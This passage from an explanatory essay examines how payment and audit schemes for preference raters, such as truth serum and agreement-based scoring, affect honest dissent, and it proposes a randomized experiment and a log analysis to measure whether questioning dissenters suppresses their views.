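Both raters have a higher expected score if they answer honestly under the truth serum, but under output agreement, the rater who finds the answer slanted has a higher expected score if they hide that opinion.

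An honest rater can still get a negative score on an item. If 30% of the pool says "slanted", that answer scores +0.44, but if only 10% does, it scores −0.49. A developer should therefore add up scores over many items before paying anyone. With five raters per item, the scores would be very noisy, because each person moves the actual share by 20 percentage points.

The incentive also depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. If everybody knows that exactly 10% of the pool are pacifists and predicts 10%, both answers score zero. The pacifist no longer loses money by dissenting but has no financial reason to be honest either.

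Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognized. In the first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items, a third of them fake. The researchers told some participants that the third with the highest truth serum scores would each earn $25, while in the control group a random third got the money. Those paid by score claimed to recognize fewer of the fake items and about as many real ones, even when the researchers also offered ten cents for every item recognized. They also took longer (7 minutes 23 seconds versus 6 minutes 28 seconds).

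The researchers had told this group that the scoring rewarded honesty, which might have affected behaviour by itself. But in another experiment, people paid by score without any explanation also claimed fewer fake items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. Both results are about false claims of knowledge, so they don't show whether a rater would keep an unpopular opinion under pressure from an employer.

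*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that under the truth serum, raters who coordinate on a dishonest strategy can earn at least as much as they would by answering honestly. The method also adds a prediction to every question and needs several raters per item.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proves that paying people when they rank pairs of items in the same order as their peers can make honesty the best strategy. Roughly, this works if someone who ranks A above B thinks a peer is more likely to do the same than to rank B above A. In the table above, only the raters who find the answer balanced meet that condition. Paying for agreement is therefore safest when raters don't know that they are in a minority, as the cost model also implies.

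Without any trusted labels, a scheme that judges raters by agreement can reward them for following a shared prejudice. Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, imagine teaching assistants who grade the same exams separately and expect a reward for agreeing. If each believes that the others favour neat handwriting, all of them may grade the handwriting, even those who know the subject. The professor sees consistent grades and can't distinguish them from honest ones. Della Penna and Reid prove that this is always possible when raters share such a prejudice, and that a small set of trusted answers is generally enough to prevent it. Developers can supply trusted answers to questions about paracetamol doses, but not to whether a political answer is balanced.

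How a developer turns scores into pay also affects whether raters have reason to be honest. Most guarantees of honesty concern the average score, so they depend on each extra point being worth the same to the rater. That isn't true for a rater who only cares about staying above the cutoff for dismissal. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard: honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. They find that no existing method meets this standard without strong assumptions, and they design one that does for questions with two possible answers.

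Developers can avoid peer comparison by paying for consistency on hidden repeats. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with consistency. Both produce worse results than a company could get by observing attention directly. In their analysis, going from 100 to 200 monitored items roughly halves the shortfall with steadily rising pay, but cuts it by only about a third with a fixed bonus. In their work on gold items, Liu and colleagues explain that thresholds do worse because a more precise test lets raters reduce their effort until they are only just passing.

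### The missing experiment

A randomized experiment could measure how much an asymmetric burden changes ratings, which no published study seems to have done.

The developer would take reference answers from an earlier set of raters, keep them fixed, and randomly assign new raters to one of three groups. The first group has no audit. In the dissent-only group, a reviewer asks for a written explanation whenever a rating differs from the reference answer. In the agreement-blind group, the reviewer sends the same message about ratings picked at random. If a fifth of ratings differ from the reference answers, the reviewer queries a fifth of this group's ratings, so that both audited groups do about the same amount of explaining. The developer pays all raters for the time they spend explaining.

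Before anyone learns the rules, all raters privately judge 40 contested pairs. The same pairs return weeks later among the ordinary work, with the responses in reverse order. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) used a similar before-and-after design to study learning, with the same people labelling the same texts before and after their main task. The effect of an audit is then:

effect = share of early dissents that become agreement with the audit − the same share without it

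The group without an audit is essential because people change their answers for no obvious reason. Suppose 30% of early dissents turn into agreement without an audit and 45% with one. The audit accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. Without it, 70% of dissents would have lasted, so the audit removed about 21% of those.

Some raters who stop dissenting after being asked to justify their answers may have been persuaded. To check, researchers outside the company could run a final round in which answers are anonymous and don't affect anyone's pay. If a rater dissents again in that round, they probably changed their earlier answers without being persuaded.

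The ordinary work should also include two sets of planted questions. One set has answers that a reviewer can look up, including some that most raters get wrong, like the paracetamol dose. These questions measure how many mistakes each audit corrects and whether it causes raters to abandon correct answers. The other set has questions on which groups of raters are known to differ. Jha found about 265 pairs in MultiPref on which crowdworkers unanimously preferred one response and experts unanimously preferred the other. Some of these splits are due to chance, so the developer would need to confirm them in a pilot. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, find that capturing the range of opinion on an item often takes more than ten raters.

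An AI judge would be a poor source of reference answers here. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority, so if their answers had been the reference, the expert majority would have counted as dissenting more often than the crowd majority.

To measure carry-over, the developer ends the audits partway through, tells the raters so, and gives them new contested pairs. If the dissent-only group still dissents less than the others, the audits have affected ratings that nobody was going to question.

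The experiment could be run with about 110 raters per group, which would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 30% to 40%. This assumes that each rater starts with eight dissents among the 40 pairs and that one person's answers have a correlation of 0.2. Detecting a rise to 35% would take more than 400 raters per group. If each of the 330 raters in the smaller version does 200 five-minute comparisons at $18 an hour, their pay would cost about $100,000, plus pay for the time spent on explanations.

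With 100 ordinary comparisons per rater, each group would also produce 11,000 ratings, enough to train a small reward model. The developer would train one per group on the same pairs with the same settings, and repeat the training several times to measure random variation. The test data should be private ratings from people who never faced an audit. It would be most useful to compare each reward model's predicted vote shares with the real ones. A leaderboard could miss the effect completely. In Jha's data, crowd and expert labels ranked the AI models in the same order despite disagreeing on individual pairs.

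If both audits increase switching equally, being questioned at all is the problem. If only the dissent-only audit increases it, the problem is that only dissenters are questioned. The dissent-only audit might also correct many more mistakes while suppressing hardly any valid dissent, in which case developers have been right to use it. The analysis has to include people who quit, because a rule that drives dissenters away could otherwise look harmless if those who remain don't switch.

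### What existing logs could reveal

A company that already questions dissenters may be able to learn from its records how the questioning affects dissent. However, comparing how often raters dissent before and after their first query can be badly misleading. If the company queries every dissent, each rater's first dissent triggers their first query, so they have no earlier dissents to count. Dissent will then appear to rise after the first query even if the queries suppress it.

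A better comparison uses dissents that reviewers didn't get to. Many companies probably query only some dissents, perhaps because reviewers are busy on certain days. An analyst can group raters by whether their first dissent was queried, then compare how often the two groups dissent over each rater's next 50 contested items. Suppose the queried raters dissent on 14% of those items and the others on 20%. The query probably caused the difference if chance decided who received one, but the difference may have had nothing to do with the query if reviewers chose the ratings that looked worst.

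Accuracy on gold items helps to explain a fall in dissent. If accuracy rises as dissent falls, some raters have probably learned to read more carefully or understood a rule. If accuracy stays flat while dissent on political questions falls, it becomes more likely that raters are switching their answers to conform. The gold items have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, and their answers should come from a source a reviewer can check. If the company picked them because a reward model assigned the answer high confidence, higher accuracy could just mean that raters have learned to imitate the model.

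The analyst should also compare raters with similar experience, in the same weeks and on the same kinds of task, because practice and working conditions may affect how people judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but not always rater identities, and usually lack records of workload, breaks and earlier assignments. Companies are more likely to have these records, so they could run this analysis when outsiders can't.
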